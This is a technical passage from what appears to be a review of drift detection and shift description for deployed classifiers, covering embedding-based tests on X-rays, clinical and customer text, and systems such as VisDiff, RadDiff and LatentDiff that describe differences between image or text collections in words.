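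The best predictor of lost performance depended on the metric. For the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, the change in the average prediction worked best. It estimated the loss with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the typical loss, and neither embedding measure clearly beat that guess. For AUROC, MMD on the embeddings did best, and the change in the average prediction did worse than guessing. Both classifiers were mediocre on these images, with average AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the difference between metrics still matters for MMC+, whose weights come from AUROC alone. A hospital that relies on the model's probabilities might need quite different weights.

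### Watching a commercial brain-haemorrhage detector

Hospitals usually buy their models and can't inspect them. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) states that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes a Stanford monitor for a commercial program that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The Stanford team retrained a vision-language encoder on the hospital's scans and reports. For each new scan, they computed the average cosine distance between its embedding and those of earlier scans that the program had correctly classified as showing no bleeding.

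The program detected 64% of the bleeds in the test set, missing 206 of 567. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the monitor raised detection to 75% and then to 81%, recovering nearly half of the missed cases. Carey calls the rise in false positives moderate but gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the monitor did better than a more sensitive setting of the program would have.

This monitor scores single scans to detect errors, whereas MMC+ compares windows to detect change. Its encoder learned from reports that mention bleeding, so a large distance from the stored normal scans may indicate a bleed rather than an unfamiliar kind of image, and the monitor works partly as a second reader. It may also be vulnerable to acquisition shift, because a new scanner could move every scan away from the stored normal ones and cause false alarms throughout the hospital.

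A related Stanford project measures agreement between networks instead of embedding distances. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks to detect bleeding and counted how many agreed with an FDA-cleared program on each of 2,919 scans. The program was wrong on 592 of them. At least one network disagreed with it on 454 of these, but on the other 138 all five made the same mistake, mostly because the bleed was very small or something else looked much like one. Treating any disagreement as a warning would also have flagged 848 scans that the program had read correctly. Fang and colleagues instead advise trusting a positive result less only if at most two of the five networks agree with it, and a negative result less only if none does. They say these thresholds may need adjusting to how common bleeding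 is. They also suggest tracking the level of agreement over weeks or months as a sign of drift. This would make the method a window-level monitor like MMC+, but they haven't tested this yet.

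## Drift in text measured with language-model embeddings

Khaki, Aditya and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data*, studied a text classifier at Amazon using about three years of monthly data, whereas the Boston X-rays covered eighteen months of deployment and effectively one large shift. The classifier identifies sentences about shopping, such as requests to buy something or check a price. The team built it on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, and trained it on about 800,000 labelled sentences.

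Khaki and colleagues embedded each month's new sentences with BERT and computed the MMD between them and the classifier's development data. They also measured the classifier's AUC and its cross-entropy loss, which is high when a classifier is confident and wrong. Over the three years, MMD rose and performance fell. MMD correlated with loss at 0.77 and with AUC at −0.65. They conclude that their method can accurately predict a decline in performance without labels.

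It is not entirely clear what their drift figure measures. The printed algorithm pools the development and new sentences, repeatedly draws two random halves from the pool, and returns the typical MMD between the halves. Both halves come from the same pool, so drift would affect this value only indirectly, by increasing the pool's spread. The software they ran may differ from the printed algorithm. They also average the embeddings in each small batch and compare the averages, which preserves a change in the mean but makes a change in variety harder to detect. With batches of 64, for example, 5,000 sentences give only 78 averages from which to estimate the spread.

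### Two trends over three years

With about 36 months of data, the correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. If the months were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with loss would run from 0.59 to 0.88. But MMD and loss both trend with time, so they would be correlated even if their fluctuations around the trend were unrelated. If the fluctuations were unrelated and each series had a correlation of 0.88 with the date, their correlation with each other would be $0.88\times0.88$, or 0.77, which is the value Khaki and colleagues found. The date would then predict the loss better than MMD does. Correlating the month-to-month changes instead would show whether MMD adds any information beyond the trend.

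Their explanation is that new kinds of sentences appeared and the classifier handled them badly. This is plausible, since language models do get worse on text from years they weren't trained on. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small model on each year of web text in three large collections and tested it on all the other years. The further apart the two years were, the worse the model did compared with one trained on the test year. The gap was larger when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older.

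Performance on a particular task can still rise or fall as text gets newer. When Thomas and colleagues grouped test questions by date, two GPT-5.6 models did worse on citation prediction for more recent scientific papers but better on questions about more recent news. A drift measure that rises every year would therefore accompany falling performance on one task and rising performance on the other. One drift measure for web text, the distance between a year's average embedding and that of 2013, grew almost every year in all three collections with an encoder from the Qwen3 family.

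Some of that drift comes from how the text was gathered. The mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind the three collections, began to cover many more sites.

A small embedding distance does not guarantee good performance either. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) compares AI-text detectors trained on ChatGPT's output. Their AUROC fell the most on text from two Qwen2.5 models, although its embeddings were the closest to those of ChatGPT's text.

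If labels arrive late, a drift measure should also be compared with simple forecasts from past scores. Thomas and colleagues found that predicting this year's score from last year's gave about a third less error than predicting it from the average of all earlier scores. Khaki and colleagues could use their monthly data to check whether adding MMD improves such a forecast.

### How a text becomes one vector

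An encoder such as BERT splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. *Pooling* then reduces these vectors to a single embedding, usually by averaging them or taking the vector of one token, such as the last. Sentence encoders are trained further to give similar embeddings to texts with related meanings.

Each BERT token vector depends on the rest of the text, so the average of these vectors can retain some information about word order. Averaging would lose word order completely if every word had a fixed vector, as in the older Word2Vec method. "The nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse" would then have the same average because they contain the same words.

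Averaging also dilutes the individual sentences, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, calculate by how much. Let a text have $k$ sentences whose embeddings $v_i$ have length 1, let $\mu$ be their average, and let $C$ be the average cosine distance between two different sentences. Then

$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2=\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}v_i\cdot v_j=1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C.$$

The average cosine similarity between $\mu$ and the sentences is $\lVert\mu\rVert$, so their average distance from the pooled embedding is

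$$1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C}.$$

For ten sentences with $C=0.4$, this distance is 0.2. For ten more varied sentences with $C=0.8$, it is 0.47, and the pooled embedding represents none of them well.

Real encoders process the whole text at once, so the formula is an approximation. Gao and colleagues tested it by joining sentences from scientific papers in groups of ten, then embedding each joined text and its separate sentences with the encoder bge-large. The more varied a group's sentences were, the further their embeddings were from that of the joined text, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

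Dilution raises the number of documents a monitor needs. Suppose one sentence in each note shifts by half a standard deviation along a known direction. A test on that sentence alone needs about 63 notes in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the change, as in the earlier example of darkened pictures. If the encoder averages that sentence with nine others that vary independently, the average moves by a tenth as much, but its standard deviation shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. The test then needs about 630 notes in each set, or about 6,300 if each note has 100 sentences. Embedding each section of a note separately avoids much of this increase but requires more tests.

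A whole-document embedding may barely change when a note loses a "not" or gives ten times the correct dose, because very few tokens differ. The effect of a missing "not" could be larger than that suggests, since the word also changes the vectors of the words around it. A hospital can measure the effect on its own encoder by editing one negation or one dose in each of several hundred stored notes and running the drift test. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and if the software cuts longer notes at that point, no test on the embeddings can detect a change in the text that follows.

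### Embedding size and the choice of encoder

Feldhans and colleagues (2021), in *Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings*, were among the first to compare drift detectors on document embeddings, using two benchmark datasets. *DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study found detectors worked better on smaller embeddings. That fits the approximation from Ramdas and colleagues. If a shift moves the mean by half a standard deviation, MMD with 500 texts in each set detects it about 70% of the time when the embedding has 384 equally variable directions, but only 40% of the time when it has 1,024. The smaller embedding loses this advantage if it doesn't capture the shift.

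Khaki and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT and two sentence encoders, with embeddings of 384 to 1,024 dimensions. They started with equal numbers of sports articles and world news articles, or of one-star and five-star reviews of restaurants and shops, and then changed the proportions. All four encoders gave similar results, though the team reports that the sentence encoders and larger models tended to detect drift sooner.

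This comparison of encoders is limited because MMD values from different encoders aren't directly comparable. The test also uses prevalence shift, where only the proportions of the two classes change, so the encoders can differ only in how far apart they place those classes. Comparing detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate would have been fairer.

### What clusters of embeddings register

The best evidence on which changes in a text affect its embedding comes from research on evaluating text generators. MAUVE, a popular measure in that field, groups the embeddings of two sets of texts into clusters and compares how often each set falls into each cluster. In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) examined which changes such clusters are sensitive to. They took the embedding at the last word of each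 text from GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and grouped these embeddings into 500 clusters. They then compared 2,500 web texts with 2,500 others they had altered in various ways.

Removing every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference. By this measure, human text without articles was closer to normal human text than GPT-2 XL's writing was. Cutting texts to a third of their length had more effect. Shuffling the words or removing all the common function words, such as "that" and "so", made the texts look very different. Swapping the first halves of texts was also detectable from the clusters, although it leaves every sentence intact and breaks only the connection between the two halves. This encoder's embeddings evidently retain a good deal of information about word order and coherence.

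Pimentel and colleagues also tried to predict attributes of a text from its cluster. Sentiment was predictable even when the clusters came from general web text, but topic and author were predictable only when the clusters came from a collection in which they varied. The embeddings must therefore contain information about topic and author that the general clusters lose. Clusters formed from a company's old customer messages could likewise lose information about a topic that customers had never raised.

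These results concern clusters, and a kernel test such as MMD might do better on the same embeddings. Removing the articles could move every embedding slightly in the same direction, too little to change many clusters but enough for MMD to detect over thousands of texts. Counting words would reveal the change immediately, because the frequency of "the" would drop to zero.

### Topic, language, style and meaning

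Word counts work well when drift changes the vocabulary, as a new topic usually does. In *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*, Sodar and Sekseria (2023) used 15,000 news articles without any sports as the reference set and added sports articles to test sets of 5,000. When 10% of the test articles were about sports, MMD gave a significant result with BERT, the document encoder Doc2Vec, and TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight.

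Sodar and Sekseria nevertheless rank TF-IDF last, because MMD also raised an alarm when the test set contained no sports articles. Their procedure probably caused this. They appear to have fitted TF-IDF to the reference articles, so it may have represented those articles differently from new ones. Doc2Vec, which also learns from the data at hand, had an average p-value of only 0.07 without drift. BERT, which was already trained, averaged 0.43, close to the 0.5 expected without drift. Fitting TF-IDF on a third set of articles would remove this bias. In *The Advantage of Language Model-Based Embeddings*, Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, found newer encoders generally more sensitive on three datasets, while TF-IDF and BERT each did well in some cases and badly in others.

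A change of language is even easier to detect with word counts, since nearly every word is different. Embeddings may be worse here, because an encoder trained to match sentences with their translations is meant to give both versions similar embeddings.

Embeddings and word counts can give contradictory results about style. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how much the writing of people and of language models changes over time. The human writing usually changed more when measured with sentence embeddings from either of two encoders, but it changed more in only 22% to 26% of matched pairs when measured with TF-IDF. *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (Kour, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that newer measures were better at recognising that two collections differed in meaning, while classical ones were more sensitive to changes in the surface of the text.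 In the web text that Thomas and colleagues studied, however, the shares of individual tokens and of parts of speech drifted about as steadily as the embeddings did, so simple counts would have detected the long-term trend.

Word counts can miss a change in a word's meaning, such as "cloud" moving from weather to computing, if its frequency stays the same. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) describes how to measure such changes in scientific texts. The method collects a term's embedding each time it occurs in an earlier and a later period, then compares the two sets by the cosine distance between their averages or by MMD. This avoids diluting the change in a single term, as a whole-document embedding would, but someone has to choose the terms.

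*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft monitors requests to its office assistant using 21 properties of each request instead of embeddings. Privacy rules keep the developers from reading the requests, so a language model labels most of the properties, including intent, subject, formality and emotional tone. Ordinary software records the language and length. The monitor compares each property separately, so a change of topic can't be mistaken for a change of style.

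They also used the labels to check a hand-built set of test requests for creating Excel files. On a scale where 1 means the same distribution as real traffic and 0 means no better than a random reshuffling, the set scored 0.284. A synthetic set scored 0.917, as expected, because they had built it to match the same properties. The drop in the assistant's accuracy rating, from 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-built set to 3.71 on the synthetic one, is more informative. The old tests had probably overstated the assistant's accuracy, though synthetic requests may also be harder for other reasons. Like direct measurements of an image, the fixed list of labels misses any change nobody anticipated.

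### Emergency calls and chatbot prompts

In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) studied dispatchers' notes on 2,574,230 emergency medical calls in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. They embedded the notes with BioLORD-2023-M, a medical text encoder, reduced the embeddings to three components, and compared them month by month. The most abrupt change came at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and the system that stored the notes. The embeddings also separated warm months from cold ones. A monitor that compares July with a reference set from January could therefore raise an alarm every year, so a reference set from the previous July would be better.

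The researchers also trained classifiers to predict from the notes whether a patient's life was in immediate danger. The classifier trained only on 2014 did worst on later years, so that shift was harmful. But all the classifiers did unusually well on calls from 2020, whichever years they were trained on. Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute this to the COVID-19 lockdown, which reduced the variety of injuries and routine emergencies and made the remaining calls easier to classify. The embeddings had also changed noticeably in March 2020, for reasons they say are still unknown. The lockdown seems the most likely cause, and if it was, a drift alarm that month would have come at the start of a period in which the classifiers did better.

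Prompts to chatbots differ greatly between users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) splits English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, by date, user group and location. It measures the shifts with MAUVE, a score that is near 0 when two sets of text differ greatly. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts but only 0.05 between locations.

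They then trained 81 models on prompts and responses from particular periods, groups or places. Using prompts from a different source, GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a model trained on data matching the prompts. The models trained on other data lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the difference was between user groups. These are large effects, given that two equally good models would each lose up to half of their comparisons. However, the loss rates don't measure how much worse the responses were, because a model can lose many comparisons narrowly.

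The low value for location is surprising because all the prompts are in English. WildChat identifies users only by IP address, so a few very active people could supply much of one city's data. The measured difference would then be between individuals rather than places. Limiting the number of prompts per address would show how much of the difference remains.

### From drifted words to retraining

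DetAIL, which Madaan and colleagues built at IBM, was an early tool for finding which texts changed after a drift alarm. It embeds each text with a sentence encoder and passes the embedding through a small network trained to reconstruct embeddings from the reference set. A poor reconstruction marks the text as unfamiliar. DetAIL then hides one word at a time and records how much the reconstruction improves. With insurance reviews as the reference set, it flagged a news sentence that blamed parents for their children's bad sleep, and "parents" and "sleep" were among the words that contributed to the flag.

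Hiding one word at a time can fail to identify the words that make a text unfamiliar. If either of two words is enough to make it unfamiliar, hiding one leaves the score unchanged, so neither word appears to matter. Like other scores for single inputs, this one also misses changes in the proportions of familiar texts.

Khaki and colleagues used the most drifted texts for retraining. They did this on another model, which identifies the subject and purpose of a request and the names in it. They compared its training data with one month of new data and picked out the samples that differed most. A larger model, which could also draw on earlier parts of the conversation, supplied the labels. They then retrained the model and tested it on requests that it should have rejected:

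| Method | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| No retraining on new samples | 73.15% |
| More copies of underrepresented training samples | 71.48% |
| New samples from clusters missing in the training data | 61.85% |
| New samples with the most drift | 59.68% |

The model did not reject a larger share of valid requests. Selecting by drift was only about two points better than selecting by cluster, and Khaki and colleagues give no margin of error. Both methods also added recent data labelled by a stronger model, which may account for most of the gain. Retraining on a random sample of the same month's requests, labelled the same way, would show how much the drift measure contributed.

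## Describing a shift in words

A two-sample test can show that a window differs from the reference set, but not how. After an alarm, someone has to look through hundreds of X-rays or notes to find the reason. DetAIL shortens the search by picking out unfamiliar words in single texts, but two collections may differ only in how often something ordinary appears. Several newer systems compare whole collections and return short descriptions of the differences, such as "more patients with chest tubes".

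Most methods for describing a shift in words work in two stages. A language model reads a few items from each set and proposes many possible differences, and a second model then checks each proposal on much more data. The work was originally split this way because early language models could read only a small amount of text at once.

### Proposing and checking differences between texts

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to propose descriptions of how two groups of texts differ. The model was given five texts from each group and completed a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Because five random texts may not show the difference, they also trained a classifier to tell the groups apart and took some examples from the texts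 it classified most confidently. By varying the examples, they obtained 60 proposals.

A question-answering model then checked each proposal on 400 random pairs, with one text from each group. For the proposal "is more positive", the question was whether text A is more positive than text B. The model answered twice, with the texts in both orders, which cancels out any general tendency to answer yes. If $V(x_1,x_0)$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the pair's score is

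$$\tfrac12\left[V(x_1,x_0)-V(x_0,x_1)+1\right].$$

The score is 1 if the model answers yes only in the order that the proposal predicts, 0 if it answers yes only in the reverse order, and ½ if it gives the same answer in both orders. The five proposals with the highest average scores become the descriptions.

The researchers tried this on 54 text-classification datasets for which people had already described the classes. They counted how often at least one of the top five descriptions had the same meaning as a person's, or nearly the same:

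| System | Success |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters), no check | 7% |
| The same, with the check | 31% |
| The same, also fine-tuned for the task | 61% |
| Largest GPT-3 (175 billion), fine-tuned, with the check | 76% |

The system also described shifts between datasets. For example, it compared two similar collections of sentences, SNLI and MNLI, and identified the SNLI sentences as the ones that describe a picture. This is correct, because SNLI is based on image captions.

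Two collections usually differ in several ways, and the user may care about only one of them. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore added the user's goal to the prompt. They tested this on 300 synthetic pairs of collections, each with one difference that mattered and a more conspicuous one that did not. For example, the user might want to know about topic when one collection was in English and mostly about sport, and the other was in French and mostly about art. With GPT-4 making the proposals, the system's answer was right 27% of the time, compared with 15% without the goal and 8% without the check.

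They also defined the size of a difference. Let $T(h,x)$, between 0 and 1, be how certain a reader is that the statement $h$ is true of the text $x$. The *validity* of $h$ is

$$V(h)=\mathbb E_{x\sim A}[T(h,x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim B}[T(h,x)].$$

Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada, with a validity of 0.16. If readers were always certain whether a review made this complaint, a validity of 0.16 would mean that the share of reviews that did was 16 percentage points higher for the subsidiary.

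### From captions to image sets

In VisDiff, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, extended the method to images. To find what is more common in set $A$ than in set $B$, the system takes these steps:

1. Draw 20 random images from each set and write a caption for each with BLIP-2, a captioning model.
2. Give GPT-4 both lists of captions and ask for ten concepts that are more common in $A$.
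3. Do this three times with new samples, which gives 30 candidates.
4. Score each candidate on all the images in both sets with CLIP.
5. Discard candidates whose scores don't differ significantly between the sets (a t-test at 0.05), and rank the rest.

CLIP gives an image $x$ an embedding $e_x$ and a phrase $y$ an embedding $e_y$, and their cosine similarity $v(x,y)$ measures how well the phrase fits the image. The basic score is the average similarity in one set minus the average in the other:

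$$s_y=\mathbb E_{x\sim A}[v(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim B}[v(x,y)].$$

Take three images in each set and two candidate phrases:

| Phrase | Similarities in A | Similarities in B | $s_y$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs in snow" | 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 | 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| "sled dogs" | 0.40, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

"Sled dogs" ranks first by $s_y$ because it fits one image in $A$ very well, although it fits the other two worse than it fits any image in $B$. The final version of VisDiff instead ranks phrases by AUROC, the probability that a phrase fits a random image from $A$ better than a random image from $B$. This was slightly more accurate in tests. Dunlap and colleagues found that an overly specific phrase still sometimes ranked first, such as "seagulls in flight" for a set of birds in flight. They attribute this to outliers, but AUROC depends only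 on the order of the similarities, so a few extreme images can't change it much.

The basic score has a simple relation to MMD. If every embedding has length 1, cosine similarity is a dot product, and

$$s_y=(\mu_A-\mu_B)\cdot e_y,$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average image embeddings. The length of $\mu_A-\mu_B$ is the distance that MMD with a linear kernel measures. Ranking by $s_y$ therefore means looking for the phrase whose embedding points most nearly in the direction of the shift. No phrase can score higher than that distance, and if the shift is at right angles to a phrase's embedding, the phrase scores zero however large the shift is.

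The researchers tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. GPT-4 graded the answers and gave half credit for partial matches:

| Pairs | Example | Top answer | Best of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | Dogs or cats in a park | 88% | 99% |
| 50 medium | SUVs or sedans on a road | 75% | 86% |
| 50 hard | Sushi with salmon or with tuna | 61% | 80% |
| 37 of style or setting | Sketches or photographs | 78% | 96% |

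Without the ranking step, accuracy on the hard pairs fell from 61% to 54% for the top answer and from 80% to 68% for the top five.

In nearly all of these pairs, the difference applies to almost every image, which is rare in monitoring. The researchers also exchanged 30% of the images between the two sets, so that a feature present in all of one set and none of the other then appeared in 70% of one and 30% of the other. The top answer was right for 49% of the hard pairs, down from 63% before the exchange. Even this difference of 40 percentage points in how often the feature appears is much larger than many of the shifts that a monitor has to detect.

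### RadDiff and chest X-rays

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tested the method on 57 pairs of groups of chest X-rays, such as patients with enlarged hearts and patients with normal ones. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, suggested the pairs and radiologists selected the useful ones. The researchers then used the radiologists' written reports to sort X-rays into the groups. VisDiff's top answer was right for 2% of the pairs, which is one pair. RadDiff's was right for 47%. The researchers added its components one at a time:

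| System | Top answer right | Right answer anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 2% | 29% |
| + captions from CheXagent | 10% | 78% |
| + ranking with CheXzero | 29% | 78% |
| + prompts written for radiology | 30% | 84% |
| + images shown alongside the captions | 33% | 87% |
| + several rounds of proposals | 46% | 86% |
| + enlarged regions (full RadDiff) | 47% | 90% |

CheXagent writes descriptions of chest X-rays, and CheXzero is a counterpart of CLIP for chest X-rays. The last column shows that CheXagent improved the list of candidate answers, while CheXzero improved the ranking. With CheXagent's captions, the right answer was in the list for 78% of the pairs, but ordinary CLIP ranked it first for only 10%. Replacing CLIP with CheXzero tripled that figure using the same list. Medical training made a much bigger difference here than in shift detection, where a general encoder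 did at least as well. Detecting a shift only requires embeddings that change when the images do, but ranking also requires matching those embeddings with phrases such as "subclavian catheter".

Running several rounds of proposals brought the next large gain. After each round, the ten best-ranked differences go back to the language model, which can refine them. In the full system, the model also marks the image regions that support each proposal, which the software enlarges for the next round. Adding these enlarged regions improved the result by the equivalent of one pair, which could easily be chance. With only 57 pairs, the margin of error on the 47% is about 13 points either way.

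RadDiff's accuracy on the 13 hard pairs was 23%, equivalent to three pairs. Replacing CheXagent's captions with real radiologists' reports and using several rounds raised this to 42%, and raised overall accuracy to 51%. The generated captions therefore still lose useful information about subtle findings.

Shen and colleagues also used RadDiff to study why image classifiers can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which clinicians cannot do. They trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, divided equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and it reached about 75% accuracy. They then compared the X-rays it confidently labelled White with those it confidently labelled Asian. For the White group, the differences included the position of implanted ports and breathing tubes. Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian group stressed normal findings, compared with none for the White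 group. Shen and colleagues conclude that such models tell racial groups apart by confounders related to how the X-rays were acquired, rather than by anatomy.

This goes beyond what the experiment tested. The position of a port reflects clinical practice, not image acquisition, and RadDiff did not examine exposure settings or scanner models. For the role of acquisition, Shen and colleagues rely on earlier work by William Lotter, who studied those settings directly. RadDiff also describes the images the classifier was sure about, which may differ in ways the classifier doesn't use. Painting out the ports and tubes and measuring the classifier's accuracy again would show whether it relies on them.

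### Rare differences and very large collections

VisDiff bases its proposals on random samples, so it can miss a difference that affects few images. If 1% of a set shows a new kind of object, three samples of 20 images will contain no example of it 55% of the time. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with newer models on pictures of cars, pedestrians and other road users, by mixing similar images from a third set into both sets being compared. Accuracy changed little until about half of the images came from the third set, then fell quickly, and no version of the method was reliable for very rare differences. Such differences can matter a great deal on the road. In one driving dataset, for example, only 42 of the 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances.

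Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, avoid random sampling by comparing the embeddings of all the images first. Their main method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each CLIP embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any one image. Ideally, each number, or *feature*, stands for one visual concept. The software names a feature by finding the words closest to it among 20,000 common English ones. It then compares how strongly the feature responds in the two sets, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

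$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of images in each set whose response falls in range $i$. Suppose a feature is either on or off. If the share of images with it on rises from 45% to 50%, the divergence is 0.0013. If the share rises from 0% to 5%, the divergence is 0.018, about 14 times as much. Comparing averages would treat the two changes alike, so the divergence is better at detecting features that are new and rare.

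The second method covers concepts that no feature represents. It trains a domain classifier on the two sets of embeddings and selects the ten images most typical of each set. BLIP-2 captions only these 20 images, and GPT-5-mini describes the difference.

The researchers tested the methods on everyday photographs. In one pair of sets, every picture showed a dog, but some in one set also showed a surfboard and some in the other a motorcycle. The added object appeared in 5% to 50% of a set. They scored each suggestion by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the true label, using a separate text encoder. VisDiff averaged 0.30, the sparse autoencoder 0.55, and a combination of both LatentDiff methods 0.68. The sparse autoencoder needed about an hour of computing, while VisDiff needed 5.4 hours.

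For a test with over a million images, the researchers split the ImageNet training set in two and removed a different group of objects from each half. Computing the embeddings took about ten hours on one graphics processor, and each comparison then took a few minutes. A monitor that already stores CLIP embeddings could skip the ten-hour step.

The average similarity in this test was a modest 0.41. When "building" was the missing group, for example, the best feature was named "builder". On the smaller sets, the sparse autoencoder's first suggestion was exactly the right word only 8% of the time, and one of its first five was right 24% of the time. Its advantage over VisDiff also nearly disappeared on VisDiff's own hard pairs (0.55 against 0.52). LatentDiff can therefore search a very large collection and identify roughly the right subject, but a person still has to look at the images.

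Sparse autoencoders work on text too. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a dictionary of 65,536 features to compare collections of documents. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) evaluates a similar method for finding differences between two models' answers, and finds that a simpler method using only a language model is competitive with it.

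### Differences that the ranker misses or misnames

A ranker can identify a true difference only if its encoder captures that difference and links it to the right words. *un²CLIP* (2025) uses a test made of image pairs that have similar embeddings in CLIP but not in DINOv2. The pairs cover nine kinds of detail that CLIP often gets wrong, including orientation, number, position and viewpoint. Dunlap and colleagues noticed the same weakness in VisDiff, which tends to rank phrases such as "a plant to the left of the couch" too low. They also found that small changes in wording could change the similarity considerably. A hospital that detects shift with DINOv2 and describes it with CLIP may therefore get a correct alarm but no useful description.

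Changes of scanner are likely to be especially hard to describe. BLIP-2's captions averaged 41 characters, which is too short to describe the texture of the noise, so GPT-4 would be unlikely to propose it as a difference. The benchmarks don't test this. VisDiff's contains no differences in image quality, and RadDiff's contains only differences that radiologists mention in their reports. Radiologists can barely see the difference between manufacturers' scanners in breast MRI, so they are unlikely to have written about it.

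However, CLIP's embeddings contain traces of the camera, and these may affect an image's similarity to an unrelated phrase. Suppose a new scanner shifts the average embedding by one standard deviation, and the phrase has a cosine of 0.03 with the direction of the shift, which is typical of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The average similarity to the phrase then moves by 0.03 standard deviations, and the phrase's AUROC is 0.508. With 10,000 images in each set, the p-value is about 0.03, so the phrase passes VisDiff's test and the hospital gets a description that has nothing to do with the scanner.

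A minimum AUROC would exclude such phrases, but also some true descriptions of rare differences. Stored records, which helped to explain the shift at Massachusetts General, are a better source for equipment changes. Direct measurements of brightness or sharpness already have names.

### Chance differences

A system that proposes many differences will find some by chance. If two sets have the same distribution and VisDiff tests 30 independent candidates at the 0.05 level, at least one will appear significant 79% of the time. Asking for more candidates can also lower their quality. *ImageSet2Text* (2025), which feeds descriptions of whole sets into VisDiff's method, found that proposals started to become meaningless when the prompt asked for 30 at once.

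A stricter threshold isn't enough if the same images are used to propose a description and to test it. Suppose two sets of 100 X-rays come from a population in which 25% of patients wear a heart monitor. The language model is shown 20 images from each set, and by chance eight of the first 20 show a monitor but only two of the second 20 do, so it proposes "heart monitors". If 20 of the remaining 80 X-rays in each set show a monitor, the totals are 28 and 22. The difference of six points is about as large as its standard error, and all of it comes from the images the model was shown. In sets of thousands of images, this effect is small.

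The remedy is to hold out some data. In their 2023 study, Zhong and colleagues split each collection in half, using the first half to propose differences and the second to confirm them. Their system produced 3,296 differences for 675 real comparisons. Its filter used only the first half, so they selected 21 differences and had crowdworkers judge them on texts from the second. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the retained differences to a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values and keeps the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$th p-value is at most $qk/m$. With $m=21$ and $q=0.1$, it kept 13 differences.

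Probably fewer than 13 in 21 of the other differences were real, because the researchers had picked relevant ones that seemed likely to pass. For the five they describe in detail, a language model estimated an average validity of 0.25, but the crowdworkers' judgments gave 0.11. The model's estimates ranked the 13 differences in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.71), so they are more useful for choosing which differences to check than for reporting how large a shift is.

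*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses one part of the data to propose descriptions of how two language models' answers differ. It then tests whether a separate model can use each description to tell the two models' answers apart on the other part, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5%.

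It also helps to test a system on sets that don't differ. Truetsch and colleagues completely shuffled the images between paired sets, which removed any difference. A version that proposed and ranked differences in one step still named the original difference in 35% of cases. They suggest that it separated the mixture into two kinds of picture and treated these as the two sets. The two-step version did this far less, because its ranker averages over each whole set. A hospital can run the same check by splitting its reference set in two at random and counting the descriptions the system returns.

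### True differences and the cause of a failure

Even a correct description of a shift may be unrelated to the model's errors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that monitoring must determine both where a shift came from and how it affects performance. It treats these as separate questions and notes that a change in the inputs alone doesn't identify the source.

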